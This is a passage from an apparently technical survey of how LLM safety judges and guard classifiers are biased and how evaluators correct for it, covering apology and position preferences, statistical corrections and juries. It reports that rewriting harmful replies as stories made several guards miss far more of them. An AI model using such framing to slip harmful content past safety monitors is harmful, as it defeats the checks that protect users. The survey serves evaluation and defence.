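| Judge | Apology, near-identical copies | Apology, two models | First position, two models | Longer wording, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | −1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +76 | +12 | −23 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −16 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +4 | 0 |
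| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −1 | −2 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −12 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | −1 |

When choosing between near-identical texts, GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy almost every time, but the apology moved its win rates by only 15 points. As with position, even a small preference can decide between such similar texts, so that test shows that a preference exists but not how strong it is. A 15-point shift is still large when comparing models, since it would raise a win rate from 45% to 60%.

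Position had the largest effect, at up to 29 points. Longer wording with the same meaning had almost no effect, unlike padding in some tests on general chat. An invented citation lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and a closing offer of further help hardly mattered.

A judge that favours apologies can still agree closely with human labels, so agreement doesn't reveal the preference. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. If half the replies are safe and none of the unsafe ones apologise, a judge that labelled replies safe only when they contained an apology would be right 90% of the time.

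These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may be less sensitive to tone. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of general chat replies so that the worse reply had the more positive emotional tone. This overturned 22% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, compared with 8% for o4-mini and 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not run the same experiment on safety verdicts.

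### Stories, news reports and bullet points

The style of a whole reply can also affect a grader that judges one reply at a time. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the original labels for at least 99% of the rewrites in each style. Four open safety graders then judged all the versions.

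The story versions caused the most trouble. The last two columns give discrimination (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the published error rates.

| Grader | Harmful replies missed, original → story | Harmless replies flagged, original → story | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 1.9 → 1.4 | −0.2 → 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 1.1 |
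| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 3.2 → 2.7 | −0.4 → 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 2.9 → 3.0 | −0.3 → −0.6 |

The missed-harm rate rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. Eiras and colleagues give WildGuard's increase as 0.12, but that is its new rate, up from 0.02. All three also flagged fewer harmless stories, so their criteria moved towards "safe" by 0.5 to 0.6. Llama Guard 3 moved slightly the other way. ShieldGemma's discrimination hardly changed.

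The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's missed-harm rate to 24% but had little effect on the other graders. Bullet points raised each grader's accuracy by only one or two replies out of 100. With 50 replies of each kind, one reply changes a rate by two points, so the smaller differences mean little.

### Why calibration and reordering don't help

Null-input calibration can't remove these preferences, because a blank reply has no tone. Suppose an apology lowers a grader's log-odds of "unsafe" by 2. Subtracting the null input's score removes the grader's constant offset but leaves this effect in place. Adding an apology to the null input wouldn't help, because the correction would then add 2 to the log-odds of every reply, including those without an apology.

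Batch calibration has a similar problem. If a grader scores apologetic replies 2 points too low and 40% of the replies in a batch apologise, the batch average falls by 0.8. Recentring the scores on that average leaves the apologetic replies 1.2 too low and the others 0.8 too high, so the gap between the two groups is still 2 points.

Reordering fails for the same reason as it does with length: the apology moves with the reply.

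A separate threshold for each style could work for a grader like ShieldGemma, which distinguished safe from harmful replies about equally well in stories and originals. The evaluator would have to identify the style of every reply and have labelled examples of each style. A regression with a term for apologies, like the one for length, would have the same problem that length control has with harmful detail, but worse. In data like WildGuardMix, where no refusal is harmful, the regression can't separate the effect of the wording on a "safe" verdict from the effect of the refusal itself.

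### Restricting the rubric to content

A more direct remedy is a content-only rubric, under which the judge checks whether the reply contains specific, usable harmful content and disregards tone, disclaimers and framing. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed text to otherwise unchanged replies. They found that most judges' verdicts barely changed, but a few judges' verdicts changed much more than they did when the same reply was graded again. A content-only rubric reduced the largest effect about tenfold. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation, instead of which reply is safer.

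A new rubric is easy to try, but judges don't always follow instructions to ignore something. Telling judges to disregard position made most of them less consistent in the *CalibraEval* experiments, and most of the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested kept applying their usual safety standard when the policy changed. The same judges did use information that was new to them. Short explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 score by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. A rubric may therefore work better when it defines what counts as usable help than when it only lists things to ignore. Some guard models use a fixed template, so they can't be given a new rubric.

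Disclaimers are relevant under some policies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* uses a rubric that includes whether a reply gives enough warnings, and one judge tended to score this higher than the others in one harm category. Under such policies, an evaluator should score warnings separately from harmful content, so that a warning can't offset dangerous instructions.

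### Explanations rarely mention the cue

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators could detect these preferences by reading judges' explanations. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a reason for each choice. Each text had an invented label about its author or date. The researchers then swapped the labels and left the texts unchanged.

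Labelling one creative text as recent and the other as from 1950 shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Across all the judges and labels, explanations mentioned the label about 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for creative writing. These averages include labels that had little effect, which a judge had no reason to mention, so they somewhat exaggerate how often judges leave out a label that influenced them.

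A few judges mentioned the labels much more often, but this did not make them more reliable. In its explanations for factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' education 76% of the time and their ethnicity 46% of the time, although ethnicity barely affected its choices. An explanation can therefore omit a cue that changed the verdict or cite one that didn't. The experiment did not cover tone, but its influence is probably even harder to detect in an explanation because tone has no explicit label.

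### Paired tests and a repeat-run baseline

A more reliable check is to change the tone, keep the content, and see whether the verdict changes. As with reversed scales, the evaluator also has to subtract the verdicts that would have changed anyway. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often this happens in nine frontier models by repeating identical prompts, adding random characters to the system prompt, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. Averaged over these checks, between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The researchers chose items that were likely to be close calls for the judges, so the rate may be lower on an ordinary test set.

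The direction of the changes matters too. McNemar's test compares the number of verdicts that moved one way, n₁, with the number that moved the other way, n₂:

χ² = (|n₁ − n₂| − 1)² / (n₁ + n₂).

When a judge's verdicts are near the threshold, random changes should go both ways about equally often. In experiments by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, adding 12 kinds of cue made Claude 3.7 Sonnet lose 384 correct verdicts, or 10.2% of those it had got right. But another 291 verdicts changed from wrong to right, so the net loss was 93 out of 4,504, or about 2%. A test of whether changes in the two directions were equally likely gives χ² = 12.5, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance, but the net effect is much smaller than 10.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained only 118, which is a much clearer case of bias.

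A grader that called everything safe would pass any test that only checks whether verdicts stay the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore includes two kinds of rewrite. The first changes the layout, wording or length but keeps the meaning, so the score should not change. The second keeps the topic and structure but reverses the correct label, so the verdict should change. To test a safety grader, the second kind could replace the usable steps in a harmful reply with harmless text in the same tone.

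### Juries

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Suppose an apology misleads each of three judges on 20% of replies. The majority is wrong on about 10% of replies if the judges' errors are independent, but on 20% if they all err on the same replies. A jury therefore helps less when its judges have similar preferences, and models trained on similar data may share many of them.

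Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three juries. One had the larger model from each family, and another had the smaller ones. For the third, they chose Command R Plus for its robustness, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for their agreement with humans and their opposite position preferences. The third jury was the least sensitive to surface features in both tests. All three juries agreed with human raters about as well as the best single judges, or better.

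Apologies and position still affected the verdicts of even the best jury, and the individual results suggest this was because the members' biases did not fully cancel out. An apology raised win rates by 6 points with Llama, 4 with Claude and 1 with Command R Plus, so no member offset the others. On position, Llama favoured the first reply by 18 points and Claude favoured the second by 16, which nearly cancel, but Command R Plus also favoured the first by 13. Evaluators can deal with position more directly by showing each judge the replies in both orders, and then choose jurors whose biases on tone differ.

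*Jagged Judges* found that the size of the jury's majority was the best inexpensive predictor of which items would get unstable verdicts. An evaluator could therefore send close votes to human reviewers. Unanimous votes may still need review, since all the jurors may have reacted to the same apology.

### Removing the preference during training

Developers can also train a judge on examples in which the attractive cue goes with the worse reply. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies that contained errors but also had a misleading cue, such as a confident tone or an invented authority. For judges that give each reply a numerical score, they minimised

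L = −log { exp(s⁺/τ) / [exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)] }.

Here s⁺ is the score of the better reply, s⁻ the score of the ordinary worse reply, and s̃ᵢ the scores of the worse replies with misleading cues. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate the sum. The loss falls as the better reply's score rises above all the others. Judges that write out a verdict were trained using reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct choice.

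| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned, ordinary training | Correct verdicts overturned, cue training | Accuracy on original pairs, cue training | Accuracy on pairs with cues, cue training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdict | 20.7% | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, score | 33.3% | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, score | 31.2% | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

Before any training, the cues overturned 26.9% of the written-verdict judge's correct choices. Ordinary training on preference data lowered that rate by 6.2 points, and the special examples lowered it by another 9.9. Results on four general benchmarks were mixed but mostly close to those from ordinary training.

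The last two columns suggest that the judges learned to dislike the cues instead of ignoring them. All three were more accurate when the worse reply carried a misleading cue than on the original pairs. In both the training and the test data, features such as a confident tone were associated with the worse reply, so a judge could do well by penalising them. Ruling this out would require test pairs in which the *better* reply has the confident tone. The same mistake in a safety grader could make it flag genuine refusals because they sound like refusals.

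Feng and colleagues checked for this when they repaired guards after training. Their method finds the parts of the network that produce the error and switches them off:

1. Freeze the guard's weights and attach an on/off switch to every attention head and neuron, the small components that make up each layer.
2. Train the switches so that the components left on reproduce the guard's correct outputs, while the components switched off, run in their place, reproduce its mistakes on replies with refusal wording.
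3. Penalise the number of components switched off, to keep that group small.
4. Permanently disable the group.

Across seven guards, this method cut errors caused by refusal wording by about 79% on the main test set while disabling between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. The F1 score for recognising genuine refusals changed by at most 2.1 points in the five guards that report refusals.

At least one guard also became stricter overall. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model caught 77% of harmful replies after the repair, up from 64%, but its F1 score fell slightly. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 168 of the 1,406 harmless replies, compared with about 79 before. Part of its apparent resistance to refusal wording may therefore come from a lower threshold for labeling any reply harmful. Both this repair and the special training require access to the model's weights, so evaluators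 who use a commercial judge have to rely on rubrics, paired tests and juries.

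## Corrections that use human labels

Human labels let an evaluator measure a judge's errors directly, whatever causes them. The judge may lean towards "safe", favour apologies or misread stories, but in each case the evaluator can count how often its verdicts differ from the labels. This needs only verdicts from the judge, so it also works with commercial judges. The simplest correction adjusts an overall figure, such as an attack success rate, and leaves individual verdicts unchanged.

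### Correcting the total

Let π again be the true share of harmful replies, and let q₁ and q₀ be the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the raw rate that a judge reports is

p = πq₁ + (1 − π)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms in π gives p = (1 − q₀) + π(q₁ + q₀ − 1). Solving for π gives the estimate

π̂ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

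Suppose a judge flags 20% of replies, catches 80% of harmful ones (q₁ = 0.80), and passes 90% of harmless ones (q₀ = 0.90). The corrected estimate of the harmful share is 0.10/0.70 = 0.143, or about 143 of every 1,000 replies. The judge would flag about 114 of those 143, miss about 29, and wrongly flag about 86 of the 857 harmless replies. That makes 200 flags, which matches the 20% rate, but the formula can't identify which replies were misjudged. Multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision would remove the false alarms but, as *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) points out, would not make up for low recall.

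This judge overstates harm when the true rate is below one third and understates it above that, so it makes models look more alike than they are.

The denominator, q₁ + q₀ − 1, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1.4 in the example, and by 10 if J is 0.1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge better than guessing, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood alternative.

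The estimate also falls below zero whenever the raw rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the true-negative rate for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, and no formula can recover the number of defects from zero flags. If such a judge catches only about a fifth of defects and flags 10% of items, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its false-alarm rate.

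### How many labels it takes

The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a limited number of labels, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π̂)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + π̂² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²,

where n is the number of replies the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful replies. Their full interval also adds a small adjustment to each count, which keeps it accurate in small samples.

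With 1,000 graded replies and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 6% to 22%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 17.5% to 22.5% and miss the true rate altogether. About three quarters of the variance comes from q₀, because most replies are harmless and a small mistake about the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Lee and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in the ratio

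m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

Here that means 148 harmless and 52 harmful replies, which narrows the margin from 8.2 points either side to 7.2.

In their example, about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because its raw rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.3, so the corrected estimate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. In the worked example above, an interval 10 points wide would take about 320 labels with the recommended split, or 440 with an equal split, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of replies.

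The method's intervals are reliable when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that the corrected 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models they tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to distinguish models of similar quality.

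An evaluator with 200 labels could also skip the judge and label a random sample of the model's replies. For a judge with q₁ = q₀ = 0.9, the analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that the correction beats direct labelling only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Many safety evaluations report rates below 17%.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. It starts from the labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust for how that sample differs from the full set:

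π̂ = ȳ + λ(p − p_lab),

where ȳ is the share of the sample that humans marked harmful, p_lab is the share of the same sample that the judge flagged, and λ controls how much the judge counts. Suppose humans mark 15% of the sample harmful and the judge flags 22% of it, compared with 20% of the full set. The sample was probably a little more harmful than the set, so with λ = 0.45 the estimate drops to 14.1%. A version called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For a poor judge this λ is close to zero, so the estimate falls back on the labels alone.

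These are the margins for the worked example, calculated from the variance formulas for 1,000 graded replies and 200 labels:

| Use of the labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction, even split | ±8.2 points |
| Error-rate correction, recommended split | ±7.2 points |
| Random sample, no judge | ±4.9 points |
| Random sample with PPI++ | ±4.0 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the general conditions under which prediction-powered methods have the smaller variance. These methods work only if the labelled sample resembles the test set. If half the labelled replies were harmful, the λ = 1 version would put the rate in the example at 25% instead of 14.3%. The error-rate formula would still give 14.3%, because q₁ and q₀ don't depend on how common harm is. An evaluator can therefore reuse the labels for another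 test set, and may be tempted to reuse them for another model.

### One set of error rates for two models

Reuse is safe only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' replies. Suppose the judge in the example still has a true-positive rate of 0.80 on a second model's replies, but its true-negative rate is 0.95, perhaps because that model's refusals are shorter and mention fewer dangerous topics.

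| | Raw rate | True-negative rate | Corrected with own rates | Corrected with model A's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.90 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Model B | 17% | 0.95 | 16.0% | 10.0% |

Model B complies more often than model A, but the shared correction makes B look more than four points safer. In general, if the shared false-alarm rate is too high by δ, the corrected rate is too low by (1 − π)δ/J. Here the error is 0.84 × 0.05/0.70, or six points. If J were 0.2, the same δ would make the corrected rate 21 points too low.

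More data would make the mistake look more certain. Sampling error in the shared q₀ cancels in the difference between the two corrected rates, and an error in J can change the size of that difference but not its sign. With 10,000 replies from each model, the interval for the difference would run from about 2.7 to 5.8 points in favour of the worse model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals:

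| Judge | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled that error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the correct direction of the difference but overstated its size.

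The judges were very weak here, which explains much of the damage. Mistral's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between them and its interval. An interval that excludes zero rules out sharing a correction, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still favoured Qwen by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded a tie.

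In safety grading, a judge's error rates are likely to differ between models, because judges respond to apologies, story form and length as well as harm, and models differ in all of these. Lee and colleagues assume instead that a judge's verdict depends only on whether the reply is really harmful. To handle unequal error rates, they suggest measuring them separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group and then combining the results, which requires labels for every group.

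*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for a task, used a fresh audit to correct its judge's figures. The judge had already been checked on an older dataset, but an expert labelled 100 new runs from the main evaluation, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed. The expert found 36 violations among the flagged runs and none among the passed runs. The raw counts give a true-negative rate of 78%, but the judge passes more runs than it flags, and reweighting for that raises the rate to 90.5%. The true-positive rate of 100% is less certain. Finding no violations in 50 passed runs is compatible with a violation rate of nearly 6% among all passed runs, in which case the judge would catch only about 82% of violations.

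Correcting each side of a comparison separately can leave the difference too uncertain to tell which side is higher. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), doing so with 288 audited verdicts gave an interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points for the difference between two conditions. More labels would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have assumed that the audited verdicts resembled the ones under test.

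### Grader effects in a regression

Scores on a numbered scale have no single true-positive rate, so evaluators need a different model for them. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, treat the grader as one influence on the score among several. They give each reply a value on a hidden continuous scale,

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model,

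where "grader" is +1 for the judge and −1 for a human, and "model" is +1 or −1 for the two models under test. The regression also estimates cut-points that divide the hidden scale into the scores 1 to 10. The judge's leniency relative to the human is then 2β₁, and the difference between the models is 2β₂, so one analysis estimates both.

The evaluator can add further terms for individual items, for reply length (as in the length regressions described earlier) and for combinations of grader and model. The combination term matters most for a ranking, because a judge that is more lenient towards models from its own family can change the order, whereas equal leniency towards every model does not. This is the same problem as unequal error rates, and estimating the combination term requires human scores for both models' replies.

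With several graders, the regression can group the humans and the judges separately. It estimates an average for each group and pulls each grader's estimate towards that average, which helps when some graders have scored only a few items. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show what the regression can detect but don't measure whether it improves real evaluations.

Some evidence comes from educational testing, where examiners have long known that human markers differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges mark 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Average severity differed by up to 219 points between judges. Calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 essays with human marks removed most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, it cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.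 The remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which an adjustment for severity can't remove.

The adjustment also stops being valid when the judge changes. Sunkavalli tested five changes of model version, and all of them shifted the marks, by up to 133 points. Marking the same 20 essays before and after each change was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

Safety graders may become more lenient as they become more capable. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted a related statistical model to language models' ratings of hate speech, with separate terms for the comment, the survey question, the rater's severity and the steps of the answer scale. Across 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for rating a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52). An evaluator who switches to a more capable grader could therefore record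 less hateful content even though the content hasn't changed.

### Correcting individual verdicts

A corrected total does not help someone decide about a single reply. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces *CallM*, which uses human labels to adjust the judge's confidence on each pair of replies. It relies on multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to match actual frequencies at every level of confidence within many groups at once.

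Suppose a judge gives the first reply a 75% chance of being better in each of 200 pairs. The first reply is longer in 100 of the pairs and shorter in the other 100. Humans prefer it in 65% of the pairs where it is longer and 85% of those where it is shorter. The judge's 75% is correct on average, so ordinary confidence calibration leaves it unchanged. Multicalibration lowers the judge's probability to 65% when the first reply is longer and raises it to 85% when it is shorter.

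The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the judge once for its confidence in each labelled pair.
2. Convert both replies to embeddings, subtract one from the other, and compress the result.
3. Run an algorithm called MCGrad, which searches these numbers for groups in which the confidence is consistently too high or too low, and corrects it there.
4. Apply the same corrections to new pairs.

The method doesn't require naming the groups in advance, though naming them helps. It also has an advantage over length control, because it uses human labels to determine how much of a length effect to remove. If longer replies really are better, or more harmful, the correction keeps that part of the effect. It also keeps any unjustified preference the labellers have for long replies.

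The experiments used five preference datasets and an open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, as the judge. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from the other methods, which included *CalibraEval* and length control, were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

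*CallM*'s gains depended on the amount of data. On PKU, with 73,900 pairs, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, and the error for length groups fell to 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next best method. On MT-Bench, with 709 pairs, *CallM* only matched the most accurate alternative, and the error for position groups was still 13.4%. On RewardBench, with about 3,000 pairs, two methods designed to correct position bias did so better than *CallM* until the researchers gave *CallM* the order of the replies.

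Part of the rise in accuracy may come from learning what people prefer rather than from correcting the judge's biases, since a model trained on tens of thousands of human choices can learn those preferences whatever was wrong with the judge. The evidence for safety grading is also weaker than it looks, because PKU's prompts concern safety but the labels used here record which reply was more *helpful*. Correcting a safety grader with these labels could teach it to prefer the reply that complies. *CallM* covers only pairwise judging so far, and its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, which may be the ones that matter in safety work.

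### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that were strongly biased toward accepting feedback as valid. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Their J was around 0.2, which would magnify errors fivefold in the error-rate formula.

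Voting helped when a minority of judges could overrule the rest. After the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, a simple majority vote gave estimates of a model's share of valid feedback that were off by up to 4.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever four of the 14 judges objected reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

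Their regression fits all the judges and models together. It assumes that judge j accepts model i's feedback at the rate

P_ij = g_i v⁺_j + (1 − g_i)(1 − v⁻_j),

where g_i is the true share of model i's feedback that is valid, and v⁺_j and v⁻_j are the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates. With 14 models and 14 judges there are 196 observed rates and 42 unknowns. That is still not enough on its own, because lenient judges and good feedback explain the same data equally well. The fit therefore includes a penalty for departing from human labels on a few of the models.

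With no labelled models, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one labelled model, the method did as well as the best vote, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

This improvement is partly an artefact of having human labels for only six models. The test covers all six when none are used for fitting but only one when five are, and the largest of six errors tends to exceed a single error. The six models were also very similar. Five had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid feedback, and the sixth had 86.5%. Predicting each model's figure as the median of the other five, without any judge, gives an average error of 1.8 points. The regression does only slightly better.

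It also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which was not true in Fiedler's biology test. It needs a sizeable labelled set, and the researchers spent about 200 hours labelling five models' feedback.

### Errors that judges share

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate quality from shared bias with few or no labels. They start from the premise that judges' scores rise and fall together both because the replies differ in quality and because the judges react to the same surface features. Averaging or voting treats both effects as agreement.

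*CARE* splits the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores into two parts. One part has few non-zero entries and describes direct links between particular judges. The other has a simple structure and describes hidden factors that affect many judges. The method treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the rest as shared biases, then weights the judges by how closely they follow the quality factor. A second version, for categorical verdicts, uses three groups of judges whose errors are otherwise independent.

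With 11 to 20 small open judges, the first version lowered the average error on all six scoring datasets, by 5% to 33% compared with plain averaging. The largest gain over majority voting was 26.8%. On the two datasets closest to safety grading, the results were mixed:

| Method | Toxic comments (CivilComments) | Safer of two replies (PKU) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| Average score | 69.0% | 71.7% |
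| MACE | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| CARE, first version | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| CARE, second version | 74.9% | 73.1% |

MACE, an older method that estimates how trustworthy each annotator is, was slightly better than either version of *CARE* at picking the safer reply. The second version of *CARE* beat a majority vote on all six classification and preference datasets, while the first did worse than a majority vote on three. But the first version was more accurate than the second on two datasets, including the toxic comments, so an evaluator needs labels to choose between them.

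The method assumes that harmfulness is the strongest factor shared by the judges' scores, and labels also help when this is wrong. If apologies move the scores more than harmfulness does, the strongest shared factor will be apology, and the method will give apologetic replies better scores. *CARE* can use a small set of human ratings to pick the right factor. The method also needs labels to detect an offset shared by all the judges. Covariances describe only how scores vary, so they don't change if every judge rates every reply one point too safe.

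### Why a reliable judge can still be lenient

Most reliability statistics do not detect fixed biases. Adding a constant to all of a judge's marks leaves their correlation with human marks unchanged, and in Sunkavalli's study every judge's correlation with human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56 despite the 219-point gap in severity. Repeating each call made the marks more stable but no more accurate. Agreement among judges is no more reliable, since all 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback.

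In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers, each against a list of ten points the answer might contain. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency that rises when the points on a checklist tend to rank the answers in the same way. KR-20 was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as for error-free verdicts on the same answers (0.5231), even though the judge wrongly credited 10.4% of absent points and wrongly denied only 0.1% of present ones.

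The KR-20 reliability coefficient mostly reflects how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate fixed at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on those differences. Zhu recommends reporting the judge's two error rates against human labels, and reporting any reliability coefficient alongside the same coefficient computed on those labels.

Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, falls both when one grader is consistently harsher than another and when graders disagree at random. In a simulation in *Skewed Score*, alpha was below zero but rose substantially after the researchers subtracted each grader's average effect, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences between graders. Alpha can also be high when the grades have other faults. Nine models in Sachdeva and Boudol's study agreed well on whether comments called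 for violence (alpha of 0.758), but the steps of the answer scale were out of order, so a stronger answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

### When the labellers disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. In the older dataset used to check the *ScopeBench* judge, all five annotators agreed on only 68 of 100 agent runs, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. Against the majority label on all 100 runs, the judge's true-negative rate was 65.4%, but one or two annotators had also flagged eight of the nine runs that counted as false alarms. The judge applied a stricter standard than the majority, and a single error rate can't distinguish that from random error.

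The treatment of contested replies affects the corrected rate. Suppose the judge in the worked example has a true-negative rate of 0.90 when contested replies count as harmless, and 0.95 when the evaluator leaves them out. The raw rate of 20% is then corrected to 14.3% under the first rule and remains 20% under the second. An evaluator can decide in advance what counts as harmful when annotators split, report the judge's error rates separately for unanimous and contested items, and give the corrected rate under each reasonable rule.

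Some disagreements between a judge and a human label are labelling mistakes, which relabelling can find. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabelled all 84 replies on which the judge and the first human label differed, without seeing either verdict. Their labels matched the judge's on 16 of the 74 apparent misses and 2 of the 10 apparent false alarms.

Rechecking only the disagreements favours the judge, however, because it can clear the judge of errors but misses replies that both the judge and the first labeller got wrong. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common these shared errors are. The second labellers should also work blind. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict and so makes the judge look more accurate.

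## How each correction changes the results of a safety evaluation

Safety evaluations commonly report an attack success rate, an over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that a model declines) and a ranking of models. A fixed preference can badly distort one of these results and barely affect another, so the right correction depends on which result the evaluator wants to publish.

### How one lean affects two rates

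Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests and refuses 3% of harmless ones. A grader marks each reply as a refusal or an answer, and any answer to a harmful request counts as a successful attack. The table shows the results we would get from graders with opposite constant offsets.

| Grader | Refusals marked as refusals | Answers marked as refusals | Reported attack success rate | Reported over-refusal rate |
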